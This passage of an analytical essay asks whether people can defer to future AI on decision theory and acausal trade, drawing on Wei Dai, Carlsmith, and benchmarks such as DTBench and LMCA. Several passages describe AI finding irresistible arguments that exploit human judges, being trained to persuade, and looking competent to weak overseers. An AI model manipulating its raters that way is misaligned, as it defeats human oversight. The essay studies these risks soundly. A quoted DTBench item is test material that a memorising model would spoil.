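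An AI's track record, in forecasting elections or designing drugs for example, is evidence about its judgment on a new problem only if whatever produced the past successes is also at work there. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters and a poor one to the stock market. People can tell these cases apart because they know something about how each kind of judgment works, and that knowledge cannot itself rest entirely on track records. It is especially unclear what past success would be evidence that an AI's views on decision theory are right.

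Some people also reject a theory because it gives a crazy answer in a particular case. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that this reaction is an intuition about how to behave, not a measure of consequences. They conclude that people also need principles they accept without proof of performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. People hold these principles, they write, because "our philosophical conscience can't deny them".

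A commenter on the essay complained that nobody believes avoiding certain losses is enough to tell people what to do. This is a somewhat fair criticism of that part of the essay, but the broader claim that the best theory is the one that gets the most utility does appear in the literature. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, present FDT as maximising utility more reliably than its rivals.

### What can still be checked

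Some questions in decision theory still have right answers. Anyone can verify that EDT recommends one box when the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. A mathematician can check Sjölander's proof that CDT does at least as well as EDT on the policy-maker's measure, given that people's models are correct and that their decision theory affects their welfare only through their acts. The benchmark that Epoch AI describes can therefore score models on 407 of its questions about Newcomb-like problems. It doesn't score the 130 that show only which theory a model's answers favour.

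Checks of this kind can also overturn an accepted view. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT is meant to be a single rule that does both. Critics can check whether its instructions are precise enough to follow and whether they have the consequences its defenders report.

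But a valid argument shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises. In Newcomb's problem, agents should take both boxes if they should hold fixed whatever their choice cannot cause, and only one box if they should treat their choice as evidence about everything. Both inferences are valid, and an AI that never made a logical error could still accept either premise. Its skill at the checkable questions would show that it understood the theories, but not which one it ought to follow.

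### How the experts divide

People often rely on experts when nobody can verify an answer. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem, and 1,071 answered. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show 39% accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31% towards one box, and 31% giving some other response. Another 714 skipped the question or said they did not know it well enough. The 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes much more strongly, by 73% to 21%.

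It is hard to tell whether training in this field brings people closer to the truth, so a majority of nearly three quarters is weaker evidence than it would be in a field where training reliably does. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a blog post about the survey's 2009 edition, reports that two thirds of philosophy undergraduates picked neither side and the rest were divided about evenly. Students who study the problem may come to see why two-boxing is right. They may also absorb their teachers' prevailing opinion, or causal theorists may be more likely to specialise. All of these would produce the same figures, and 48 people is a small group.

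The lack of agreement after 57 years is equally hard to interpret. Realists about decision theory hold that one theory is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, while anti-realists hold that there is no such fact and that people who adopt a theory are adopting a standard for their own choices. Anti-realism would easily explain the disagreement, since people with different standards would have no fact to discover that would lead them to agree. It is unusual for informed people to agree on every payoff and probability in a problem and still disagree about what to do.

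Yet people can disagree for a long time about a question that has an answer. Neal attributes the disagreement to the habit of discussing the problem in the abstract, and Sjölander to vague definitions and the failure to state a measure of performance. If either is right, disagreement should shrink as people describe the problems more carefully. If people still disagreed after doing so, that would be stronger evidence for anti-realism than the present disagreement is.

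Another argument for anti-realism starts from the fact that decision problems are idealisations that stipulate what an agent can do. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes a "Floating Decision Theory", which recommends that someone falling from the Empire State Building float to the ground. Floating would be the best choice if it were available, but nobody would credit the theory for recommending it. It is similarly doubtful whether an agent in Newcomb's problem can leave with $1,001,000. CDT treats a full opaque box and the extra $1,000 as a combination the agent might still get by taking both boxes, while FDT gives that outcome no more weight than the predictor's 1% error rate allows. If no fact determines which possibilities a decision problem should leave open, no fact determines which theory handles the problem best. A realist will reply that some idealisations are better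 than others, as in physics, but in physics experiments help to show which are better.

### Deferring when there may be no fact

Suppose helping distant civilisations would mean giving up 4 units of value and would be evidence that they are giving 10 units in return. An evidential reasoner values the policy at +6 and a causal reasoner at −4. Even if a later AI estimated the loss and the correlation perfectly, it would still need a decision theory to choose between those totals.

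If realism is true, one of the totals is the right one to act on, and a better reasoner may have a better chance of finding it. The judge's accuracy then has the same meaning as in the earlier calculations about waiting, though nobody can measure it. If anti-realism is true, whether the deal is sound has no answer until someone supplies a standard. Two equally capable AIs could then reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. People who chose one of them to defer to would in effect be choosing a decision theory, perhaps without knowing which.

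Deferring to an AI could still help people who doubt that there are facts about which decision theory is correct, because people often do not know what their own principles imply. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that their argument doesn't require realism and compare decision theory to ethics, where someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still reflect on which principles are most compelling. An AI could do much of that work, for example by showing a person who accepts CDT that it will cost her money in the two-box sale and asking whether she still accepts it. The AI's judgment would then be accurate if it matched what the people who deferred to it would endorse after careful thought. Its starting principles would therefore matter a great deal, because an AI that began from someone else's principles could reason without error to a policy those people would never accept.

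## Whether AI skill in philosophy will keep pace

An AI that started from the right principles could still judge acausal trade badly if it reasoned badly from them. AI systems have lately made advances on mathematical problems on which researchers had been stuck for a decade or more. Wei Dai has argued for years that skill in mathematics does not imply that AI will soon outdo people in decision theory. An AI can quickly and reliably tell when it has made a mistake in mathematics but almost never can in philosophy, so the two skills could grow at very different rates.

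### Questions without a method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they face questions they have no established method for answering. This connects it to a well-known weakness of machine learning, which is that systems tend to extrapolate more or less at random on cases unlike those in their training. People sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused and stop to think, as with Dai's example of whether insects deserve moral concern. A bargain with partners whom nobody can ever contact is strange in the same way.

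Philosophical thinking seems to work on almost any problem, but it is very slow. People have spent thousands of years on some questions without reaching a final answer. Philosophers have made more progress by developing general methods. They helped work out the scientific method instead of settling scientific disputes one at a time, and they did something similar for mathematics with logic. Metaphilosophy would develop such a method for philosophy itself, but Dai reported in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that the work was going slowly and that almost nobody else was doing it.

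Dai calls philosophy, in a sense, the opposite of mathematics. The difference lies in what it takes to settle a claim:

- In mathematics, there must be a proof that a checker accepts.
- In philosophy, there must be an argument such that, for every objection, there is a reply that survives every further objection, and so on.

A mathematical proof may take centuries to find but is comparatively quick to check. Dai suspects that in philosophy, no fixed number of rounds of debate would be enough for every problem.

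Dai also compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can revise its earlier output, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last output is correct, but nobody reading the output can tell whether another revision is coming. This is a problem for deferring to an AI on acausal bargains, which require a commitment on a particular date. Even if the AI would eventually reach the truth about decision theory, it might later withdraw the answer it gave on that date.

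Dai argues that training a model on the work of good philosophers may not teach it to do philosophy well. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing as a result, which affects later proposals and evaluations. Philosophers leave few examples of good new ideas for a model to learn from, and training data can't record the changes because they happen inside philosophers' heads. Evaluation looks easier to learn, so developers might train a model to evaluate arguments and then have a computer search for the ones it rates highest. Dai thinks this could work but sees no basis for confidence that it will.

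A model might agree with philosophers on every question they have discussed and still reach different answers in the long run. One commenter suggested testing successively better models against human reasoning kept out of their training data. Dai answered that the test could miss classes of problems that nobody has thought of yet. Before philosophers knew of Newcomb's problem, for example, a tester would have had no reason to include anything like it.

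### Six-fingered hands

Dai made the argument more concrete in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time produced beautiful landscapes but also people with four or six fingers on a hand. Dai listed the likely causes of the bad hands and asked which also apply to philosophy.

| | Drawing hands | Doing philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| **Good examples in the training data** | Scarce | Scarce |
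| **Share of the training data** | Low | Low |
| **Producing more good examples** | Easy, by taking photographs | Slow |
| **Explicit understanding of the subject** | Good | Poor |
| **Recognising an improvement** | Easy for anyone | Hard |

The top two rows list reasons AI was bad at drawing hands, and the other three list reasons developers could expect to fix the problem. Philosophy has the same difficulties but none of the remedies. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands, as one would expect from the table, but this is weak evidence about philosophy because the improvement depended on those remedies.

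Another commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as flawed as the hands, and that people notice errors in hands more easily. Dai disagreed, arguing that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. But the commenter's suggestion may apply to philosophy, where an argument about acausal trade could contain an error as basic as a sixth finger and still seem sound to almost every reader.

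The reason good examples are scarce is also unclear. Plenty of good philosophy may exist that nobody has sorted from the bad, in which case developers could pay philosophers to sort it. Or people may not be able to tell good philosophy from bad well enough to sort it, in which case more money would not help. Dai gives some credence to both explanations.

Few people are trying to find out whether AI skill in philosophy will keep pace. In 2024 Dai complained that more people were visibly working on getting AI to draw hands than on its philosophical reasoning. Dai's 2023 essay describes four acquaintances who had thought about the problem. One expected the first advanced AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and planned to leave philosophical questions to the copies. Another had an unpublished solution and no time to write it up. The third kept the subject at the back of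 their mind, and the last thought it important but was better suited to other work. Dai's 2026 interview with Forethought covered "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody notices. Developers had an obvious reason to fix hands because every customer could see the fault, but few would complain about a subtle error in decision theory.

### What a checker makes possible

Mathematicians can settle doubts about a proof without relying on anyone's reputation. Lean, a proof assistant, checks a proof mechanically once someone has written it as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

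Lean can check an AI's proof as well as a human's. The mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered a $1,000 prize. They had ChatGPT write the proof in Lean, which then verified it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, cites the case in a talk and adds that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to make advances on ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company spent less than $2,000 on each and published Lean versions of the proofs. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve at that price.

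If a program can recognise correct answers, a model's wrong attempts cost money but don't mislead anyone. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in one attempt out of 20, and people let it make 100 independent attempts. With such a program, they have a 99.4% chance of getting a correct answer. Now suppose they have only a human judge, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Only 19% of the answers the judge accepts will be correct, and more attempts would not raise that proportion. Training would suffer too, because developers who rewarded the model whenever the judge accepted an answer would reward wrong answers about four times as often as right ones.

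The gap may widen as developers spend more on each task. In November 2026 James Tillman wrote in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter that early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more computing power on a task than they had used in training, while some recent ones keep improving far beyond that point. Tillman thinks this probably works best where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics or hacking. If so, spending more on the same model could make it much better at mathematics but hardly better at philosophy. Tillman also expects the benefit to spread to other fields as AIs learn to notice subtler differences in quality. Both claims are conjectures, and the second would narrow the gap.

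It is harder to say how good AI already is at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models give worse answers than doctoral students but better ones than most undergraduates. That makes AI's abilities seem very uneven, since it already advances open problems in another field. But this is one reader's impression, and benchmarks of conceptual reasoning are a better guide. Part of the apparent gap could also come from philosophy's lack of a reliable way to check answers. Mathematicians know that an AI has surpassed them when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof they could not find, whereas philosophers might see an AI that surpassed them as merely eccentric.

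### Judges who can be persuaded

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A proof checker can catch a rater's mistake about a proof, but philosophy has no equivalent, so a model may learn to write whatever its raters find convincing.

A judge who is good enough for weak AI systems may fail with strong ones, because a system that searches through more arguments is more likely to find the judge's weakness. Suppose a judge ranks arguments perfectly, except that one in every thousand is irresistible regardless of its merits. If an AI offers 10 arguments, the judge picks the best one about 99% of the time. If it offers 10,000, they will almost certainly include an irresistible one, and the judge will pick that instead.

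Developers might also deliberately train AI to persuade people. Dai expects this, and warned in a comment on the 2024 essay that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. If humans kept a veto over an AI's decisions about acausal trade, such arguments could persuade them not to use the veto.

Bentham's Bulldog has more faith in human judges, because people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. It is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work than to match it. This is a fair point about skill, but a skilful argument can have a false conclusion. Decision theorists who favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem can presumably recognise a clever defence of taking one, even though they reject its conclusion. An AI might also choose from thousands of drafts the one most likely to persuade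 readers, which Parfit did not do.

Raters may also be too hard to persuade. A podcast summary from Forethought suggests that people could lock in something mediocre by selecting against moral reasoning that seems weird to them. The conclusion that humanity should spend resources on the goals of civilisations it will never meet is especially weird. If raters marked it down on sight, the model would learn to avoid it, whether or not the case for evidential cooperation is sound.

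One of Dai's commenters doubted that any of this would lead to disaster. The commenter argued that people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would refuse to hand power to them, just as nobody would employ AIs as mathematicians if they were bad at mathematics. But people can notice bad mathematics because they can check it, and the comparison assumes that they can check philosophy too. The commenter also asked why philosophy deserved more attention than other things that people evaluate badly, such as economic policies that look good and aren't. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but may not recover if, for instance, they use new technology to lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. They may also not recover from an irrevocable commitment to a bad acausal bargain.

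### The human precedent

Humans are the best evidence that a mind can become good at philosophy without any training aimed at it. Evolution selected for reproduction, and as Bentham's Bulldog points out, people who got Newcomb's problem right were no more likely to pass on their genes. But evolution also produced a general ability to reason, which people use to know things they cannot check. For example, they know that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. An AI might likewise acquire philosophical ability as a by-product of learning to reason about everything else. Its developers could also train for that ability directly, which evolution did not do.

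Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI will likely at least get closer to them than humans do. One reason for this optimism is that philosophy needs almost no experiments, so vast numbers of capable AIs could do it without the delays of laboratory work. But as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, this only shows that AIs could produce arguments quickly. Experiments also show scientists where they have gone wrong, and philosophy mostly lacks that check.

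The human precedent is weaker for decision theory than for everyday knowledge. Almost everyone agrees about the stars, but philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem with the faculty that evolution gave them, and an AI with a similar faculty might get stuck in the same place sooner. Developers also have to aim at some measure of philosophical competence rather than the competence itself, and the most obvious measure is human raters' approval.

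Someone might object that people know the answers to some philosophical questions only because the answers depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain everything people know, since the nature of time doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog adds that where the answers do depend on attitudes, the AI's task is easier, because it can study what people would care about under various conditions. If anti-realists are right about decision theory, an AI could gather evidence in this way about which theory a person would endorse on reflection.

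Bentham's Bulldog also admits that better reasoning may only make beliefs consistent, in which case an AI with bad starting points would still be wrong.

### If philosophy is a science like any other

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) bases a different argument for optimism on Williamson's theory of philosophy. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. On this view, theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy progresses through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, rather than through visionary leaps.

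If Williamson is right that the methods of science and philosophy largely overlap, an AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy. Developers could also have many copies of an AI work on small problems at once. The post still sides tentatively with Dai. It quotes a 2023 remark in which Dai found it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy, when humans seem to make progress in them so differently.

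A commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematical proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data. The rule considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. It predicts the next observation by adding up the weights of the programs that agree on it. No computer can carry out the rule in full, but it makes precise what learning from evidence could mean. Philosophers have no comparable formal account of philosophy.

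This lack may matter less than it seems, because scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone wrote down such a rule, and AI did not become good at science by following it. The more important difference, which another commenter mentioned, is that contradictions are harder to spot in philosophy than in mathematics, and observations don't readily expose errors in hypotheses that are hard to test. Even if Williamson is right about the methods, AI could learn philosophy more slowly, because a learner also needs to know when it has used the methods badly.

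The gap would then be uneven within decision theory. An AI might lag only on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which theory to follow or how much weight to give partners whose existence nobody can confirm.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* put even more weight on feedback, arguing that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked for examples of philosophical questions that anyone had clarified that way. If the commenter is right, acausal trade is among the least promising subjects for human or AI reasoning, because reasoners can get no feedback from their trading partners.

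The same commenter suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Someone else replied that this would make the matter more urgent, because people should then decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves.

### Being able to and being disposed to

An AI may be able to reason well about a question and still not do so. Joe Carlsmith considers this the larger problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. He distinguishes the capability to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, from the disposition to do it.

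Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, because an AI that is better than humans at everything will also be better at that. For example, a superintelligent AI deciding whether some unfamiliar way of influencing people counts as manipulation will know how humans would extend their concept of manipulation to the new case. The danger is that the AI will extend the concept in some other way, or not care about the concept.

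According to Carlsmith, the disposition may be unusually hard to instil because people cannot check philosophical answers even after a delay. They cannot yet check a forecast about 2040, but they can score the forecaster on shorter-range questions. In philosophy they can watch opinions converge, but that does not show that the consensus is right. Some ways of reasoning may also be peculiar to humans. Different intelligent species would probably predict the safety of new technologies in similar ways, but they might extend moral concepts quite differently. An AI could therefore learn good forecasting habits from its general training and still need specific training to reason about ethics as humans would.

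Carlsmith says that if AIs take a wrong approach to decision theory, the effects on conflict and negotiation could be catastrophic. But he doesn't think people must solve problems like this now, or even know how they will be solved. Most philosophical mistakes are not permanent, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. People could begin with AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue, then use them to work out how to handle the more delicate questions, which is itself a form of deferral.

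The prediction about capability is nearly true by definition once an AI surpasses humans at everything. Dai worries more about the period before that, when an AI might surpass humans at most things. Carlsmith grants that the timing could matter and that, if it does, teaching AIs philosophy early could be worth a lot of effort.

Dai replied in a comment under Carlsmith's essay that feedback from human philosophers is slow and expensive and has no trustworthy foundation, and that it is far from clear any technique in sight can solve this. Dai thinks that if AIs became more competent than humans in most areas while their philosophy lagged or was distorted, it would probably be too late to stop. Dai also doubts that human evaluations are safe against superhuman optimisation, and says that methods for helping people supervise stronger AIs have been unimpressive so far and face special difficulties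 in philosophy. An AI might therefore look philosophically competent but lack important parts of human philosophy when people need them.

Dai also questions the goal of human-like philosophy, arguing that humans disagree so much that many of their philosophical views, and many of their ways of doing philosophy, must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition or try to make AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and Dai finds neither option attractive. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people may endorse different philosophies and compares this to the question of whose values an AI should serve. For acausal trade, choosing a tradition could amount to choosing a decision theory.

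Dai later added that there was a narrow path from this situation to a pause, which would require the AIs themselves to realise that they were bad at philosophy and understand the strategic implications. Dai expects AIs to lack this strategic competence by default but thinks it may be somewhat easier to supply than philosophical competence. An AI with this competence would be useful even if it could not settle the theory of acausal trade, because it could decline to commit anyone to a bargain and leave the decision open for a better judge.

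## What tests of conceptual reasoning show about current models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026, having built it with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The index is meant to measure how well AI models do conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines this as reasoning about questions with limited evidence and no practical way to verify the answer, so that people must rely heavily on argument.

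They want to know when AI can help reduce the risks of advanced AI, not whether it can judge acausal bargains, but the two jobs are hard for similar reasons. In a forum copy of the announcement, Emery Cooper of Redwood notes that people have no comparable case for predicting AIs more capable than any human, and that they may have to get some things right the first time. Both points also apply to a bargain with a civilisation that nobody can observe.

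The index combines three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What models do | Test items | Estimated ceiling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LMCA** (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) | Rate arguments against a text | 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 85 | 60% |
| **ACCoRD** (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) | Report beliefs and preferences that should fit together | 567 consistency constraints | 100 | 20% |
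| **DTBench capabilities** (Decision Theory Benchmark) | Answer multiple-choice questions | 407 questions | about 100 | 20% |

Random guessing scores 0. The highest score researchers expect is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91, because even an ideal judge would not exactly reproduce the noisy human ratings in LMCA. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 ± 2.1. At most 20 of those points came from DTBench, so Opus 5 earned at least 53.6 of the 71 points realistically available on the other two benchmarks.

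Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models have probably passed 73.6. This rise is some evidence against Dai's fear that AI will stay bad at philosophy while it improves at everything else. It doesn't show that philosophy is keeping pace, because points on this index can't be directly compared with progress in mathematics. Cooper and colleagues say that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof. They cite a 2026 report in which the evaluation group METR found that AI agents had much worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to check.

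### Decision theory questions with right answers

DTBench began with a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and his colleague Cooper checked every answer. Guessing gets 40% right, according to Epoch AI. Less than two years after the paper, Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, missing about eight of the 407 questions.

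*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between similar AI agents, reproduces one of the questions. Alice is about to play the version of Newcomb's problem in which she can see into both boxes. Should she buy and wear a sleep mask? The options are "yes", "no" and "not enough information".

The mask's value depends on which theory Alice follows. Suppose she follows EDT, and the predictor is 99% accurate and foresees whether she will wear the mask. Without the mask, she will see inside the opaque box and take both boxes, as in the earlier case of the free look. The predictor expects this and usually leaves the opaque box empty, so her expected payoff is $11,000. With the mask, she faces the ordinary problem and takes only the opaque box, for an expected $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the mask. If she follows CDT, she will take both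 boxes with or without the mask, so she should not buy it. If she follows FDT, she has no use for the mask because she would take only the opaque box even if she could see the million inside.

To solve a problem like this, a model must keep track of what Alice will know at each step, what the predictor foresees, and what her theory tells her to do. A model couldn't do this reliably by repeating a familiar verdict about Newcomb's problem. An AI that can do it could help people see what their own theory implies about a proposed bargain, and point out when they misapply it.

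Even a perfect score on these tests would not show which decision theory a model ought to follow, and training can change which theory it favors without much effect on how well it reasons. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that after four small models were trained to avoid risk, their general knowledge and conceptual reasoning stayed much the same, while their agreement with evidential decision theory fell somewhat.

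DTBench also leaves out much of what makes acausal trade hard. Its questions concern accurate predictions and copies or near copies, so the strength of the correlation is usually clear from the question. A later AI will have to estimate for itself how strongly its choice correlates with the choices of distant civilisations, and the gain from trade depends on how strong that correlation is. A score of 98% is good evidence that a model can work out what follows from a correlation, but little evidence that it can estimate one.

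### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA deals with questions that have no agreed answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important. They therefore ask models to rate arguments rather than say who is right.

It helps to know exactly which claim an argument challenges. For example, utilitarianism runs into trouble when total wellbeing is infinite. This is a sensible objection to unqualified utilitarianism but nearly irrelevant to a version proposed only for finite cases. People can agree on that whatever they think of utilitarianism.

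Each item in LMCA pairs a position text with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including centrality, strength and overall quality. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. A critique with a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 0.5 refutes about a quarter of the position.

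One position text offers a proof that people can derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 only reports Aunt Dahlia's moral belief without endorsing it. Another critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2, because saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

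Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. It described premise 1 as "grammatically descriptive", but then objected that the premise contained hidden moral content, which it called a well-known fallacy. Rating the critique correctly requires recognizing that this familiar objection doesn't apply here. Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as fairly typical, since the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Prompts with worked examples prevented some of these failures.

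Longer reasoning did not reliably help the models of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better with its "thinking" mode on, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse. The researchers' best guess was that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit does not carry over to conceptual reasoning. That supports Dai's suspicion that the methods behind AI's recent successes depend on checkable answers. But newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones, so other improvements seemed to help here too.

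### Agreement with a few people

According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The score measures how closely the model agrees with the experts about which arguments rate relatively high and low. Correlation ignores uniform differences in scale, so a model that gave every argument exactly half the experts' average rating would still score 100.

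The dataset has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments. After one rating for each argument, only 679 remain, so at least 782 arguments, more than half, have just one rating. Cooper rated all but 16 arguments, so on most of the dataset, agreeing with the experts means agreeing with Cooper alone.

Competent people give similar ratings to some extent. In 2025, four to six people independently rated a test set of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an average error of 0.169 measured against the raters' final average, compared with 0.081 to 0.127 for the raters' own initial ratings.

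Some disagreements remained after the raters discussed them. In one case, the position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. A critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and finds it strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, but a fourth, Cooper, gave it 0.35. The raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. If Cooper had been the only rater, a model that agreed with the other three would have lost points.

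Arguments about acausal trade often rest on intuitions, such as whether it is absurd to count a choice as a reason to expect something it cannot cause. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have to take a side when a position depends on a contested view, such as that people should take one box in Newcomb's problem. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but add that other raters might have produced other results. Their raters, who were not a random sample, included Oesterheld, who introduced ECL, and Chi Nguyen, who co-wrote the FAQ that urges people to make future AI more likely to practise it. Committed causal decision theorists might well rate the same arguments differently.

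Models could also score well without following the arguments. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by learning to recognise the researchers' style.

LMCA can show that a model judges arguments about as well as its expert raters, but not that it judges them better. If a future model gave an argument a low rating because of a flaw that every rater missed, the model's score would fall. This is the most serious limit for deferral, because people who already have access to such experts gain from waiting only if the later judge is better.

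### Consistent beliefs

ACCoRD tests whether separate copies of a model give consistent answers when asked for related probabilities or preferences, so it needs no expert opinion about the right answer to any philosophical question. For instance, a model's probability for A should be at least as high as its probability for A and B together. Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

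In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld gives an example from decision theory. A model is asked, in separate questions, how confident it is that people should take one box in Newcomb's problem and how confident it is that EDT is correct. If EDT is correct, people should take one box, but one-boxing could also be right for other reasons, such as FDT being correct. The model should therefore be at least as confident in one-boxing as in EDT. If it answers 50% for one-boxing and 60% for EDT, we can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing which theory is right. To avoid the mistake, the model must work out how the two claims are related while seeing only one of them at a time.

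An AI with inconsistent preferences can lose out in a bargain. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, often chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize but put a higher value on one with a small chance of a large prize. People did the same in 1970s psychology experiments. Suppose an AI values the riskier gamble at $5 and the safer one at $4, but prefers the safer one when it has to choose. A trader could sell it the riskier gamble for $5, exchange that for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $4, leaving the AI $1 poorer.

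An AI that is 99% confident in one-boxing and 95% confident in EDT passes Oesterheld's test, and so does an AI with confidences of 5% and 1%. If there is a fact about which theory is correct, at least one of them is badly wrong. An AI that answered 50% to every question would also pass.

Oesterheld tested whether consistent models also tend to be good judges of arguments. For each of 398 rewordings of critiques from LMCA, Oesterheld compared a model's average rating of the original with its average rating of the rewording. Ratings vary from run to run, so the two averages will differ a little by chance even if the model treats both versions alike. To correct for this, Oesterheld squared the difference between the averages and subtracted (Var X + Var Y)/n, where Var X and Var Y are the variances of the two sets of ratings and n is the number of samples in each. Oesterheld then divided the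 result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, so that a model would not look consistent merely because it rated everything alike.

Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error in judging arguments was 0.38, but it fell to 0.19 when one extremely inconsistent model was included. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, although it had done no better than random ratings in the 2025 ranking of judges. Oesterheld also tried 116 combinations of prompt and settings on GPT-5 Nano and found a correlation of 0.24. A similar trial with Claude Haiku 3 found almost no correlation.

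More capable models are not always more consistent either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that when a specific claim implied a broader one, smaller models were more likely than larger ones to give the broader claim the higher probability, as logic requires. This does not necessarily mean the larger models reason worse overall. A low score on ACCoRD is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's views on the subject, but a high score is only a weak reason to trust them.

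### If a model reached the ceiling on all three

Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027. They are very unsure when ACCoRD scores will do so, and DTBench scores have almost reached that point. One can estimate roughly how much a perfect score should change a decision to defer.

Suppose the people who were 80% sure of their deal learn that their later AI has reached the ceiling on all three benchmarks. Before this, accepting was worth 6 to them and deferring 5.55, and the AI had a 70% chance of being a good judge (right 95% of the time) and was otherwise a bad one (right 30% of the time). Suppose also that 95% of good judges would reach the ceiling, as would 95% of judges who reason well from bad starting principles, but only 10% of judges who are bad because they reason poorly.

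| Why bad judges are bad | Chance that the AI is a good judge | Its expected accuracy | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always poor reasoning | 96% | 92% | 7.22 |
| Half poor reasoning, half bad principles | 81% | 83% | 6.26 |
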